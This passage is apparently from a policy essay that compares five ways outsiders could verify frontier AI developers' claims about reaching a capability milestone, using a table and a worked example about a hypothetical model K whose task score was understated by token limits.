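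Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes a similar approach. It reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such measures. This is better than asking readers to trust the figures, provided the evaluators can publish any disagreement.

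### Five designs compared

These scores assume that each design works roughly as intended:

| Design | Who can check | What they can check | Delay | Independence | Harm from leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only made public | Anyone, once the model is on sale | Very little before release | Often months | High | Very low |
| Claim and evidence made public | Anyone with the expertise | Reasoning, statistics and published logs | Days or weeks | High | Low to medium |
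| Vetted review with published conclusions | A few evaluators | Potentially the model, records and staff | Weeks or months | Low to medium | Low |
| Confidential review for government | Officials and their experts | Whatever the law or the developer allows | Weeks or months; the public may never hear | Medium | Low |
| Total research transparency | Anyone who can pay for the computing | Nearly everything except weights and some data | Almost none | High | High |

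Vetted review gets a low to medium score for independence because developers currently choose most of the evaluators. The score would be higher if funding were pooled and a third party assigned the evaluators. A government reviewer doesn't need the developer's fees, but may want the country's leading company to succeed or may have promised ministers that the company's models are safe.

The scores for the two most open designs also depend on enough competent people taking an interest. Thousands of people can read a published risk report, but perhaps only a few dozen will examine its logs carefully.

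### One milestone under each design

Suppose a developer has defined a milestone as a 70% success rate on AI research tasks that take a person a week. On 1 March, its internal model K completes 26 of 40 private tasks, or 65%, and the company concludes that K hasn't reached the milestone. But K failed six tasks because it ran out of tokens. With twice as many tokens, it would complete four of those six, for a total of 30, or 75%. The company plans to release K in September.

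**Only the claim is made public.** Under Kokotajlo and Ball's rule, the company would say nothing, because it thinks K is below the milestone. If a stricter rule required it to announce negative judgements too, outsiders would know about K in March but couldn't test it until September. By then the company would have used K for research for six months and might have changed it.

**Claim and evidence made public.** The company publishes the score and logs, with task details removed. On the first day, a statistician points out that a score of 26 out of 40 has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, so the result can't show that K is below 70%. A week later, someone notices that six attempts stopped at the token limit. Outsiders now have a good reason to doubt the company's conclusion, but they can't rerun K with more tokens.

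**Vetted review with published conclusions.** Three evaluators get access to K for ten business days. They notice the six interrupted attempts, repeat them with double the budget and report in May that K has plausibly reached the milestone. The company redacts the budget because it might help rivals estimate K's running costs. Readers learn the conclusion, but not that it depends on the larger budget. If the evaluators had overlooked the interrupted attempts, nobody else could have corrected them.

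Under confidential government review, an agency with strong powers could demand the logs in March, order a new test and require extra safeguards within weeks. An agency that received only a summary, as under California's rules for internal use, might read "65%, below the milestone" and take no action. In either case, academics wouldn't know that K existed.

Under total research transparency, outsiders see the interrupted attempts on 1 March and buy computing time to repeat them. They have the score of 75% within days, and anyone can rerun the test with a different budget. Competitors can also study how the company trained K, as can a secret project that ignores every safety rule. The company can't safely reuse the 40 tasks for its next model because the solutions are public.

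The corrected score has a standard error of 6.8 points, so if nothing else is known about the model, there is roughly a 77% chance that K's true success rate is above 70%. People would still have to decide whether that probability is high enough to trigger safeguards, and whether the larger budget is a fair test.

The company could get most of the benefit with far less risk by both publishing its evidence and giving vetted evaluators access. An outside reader could spot the interrupted attempts in the public logs and tell the evaluators, who could rerun them the next day.
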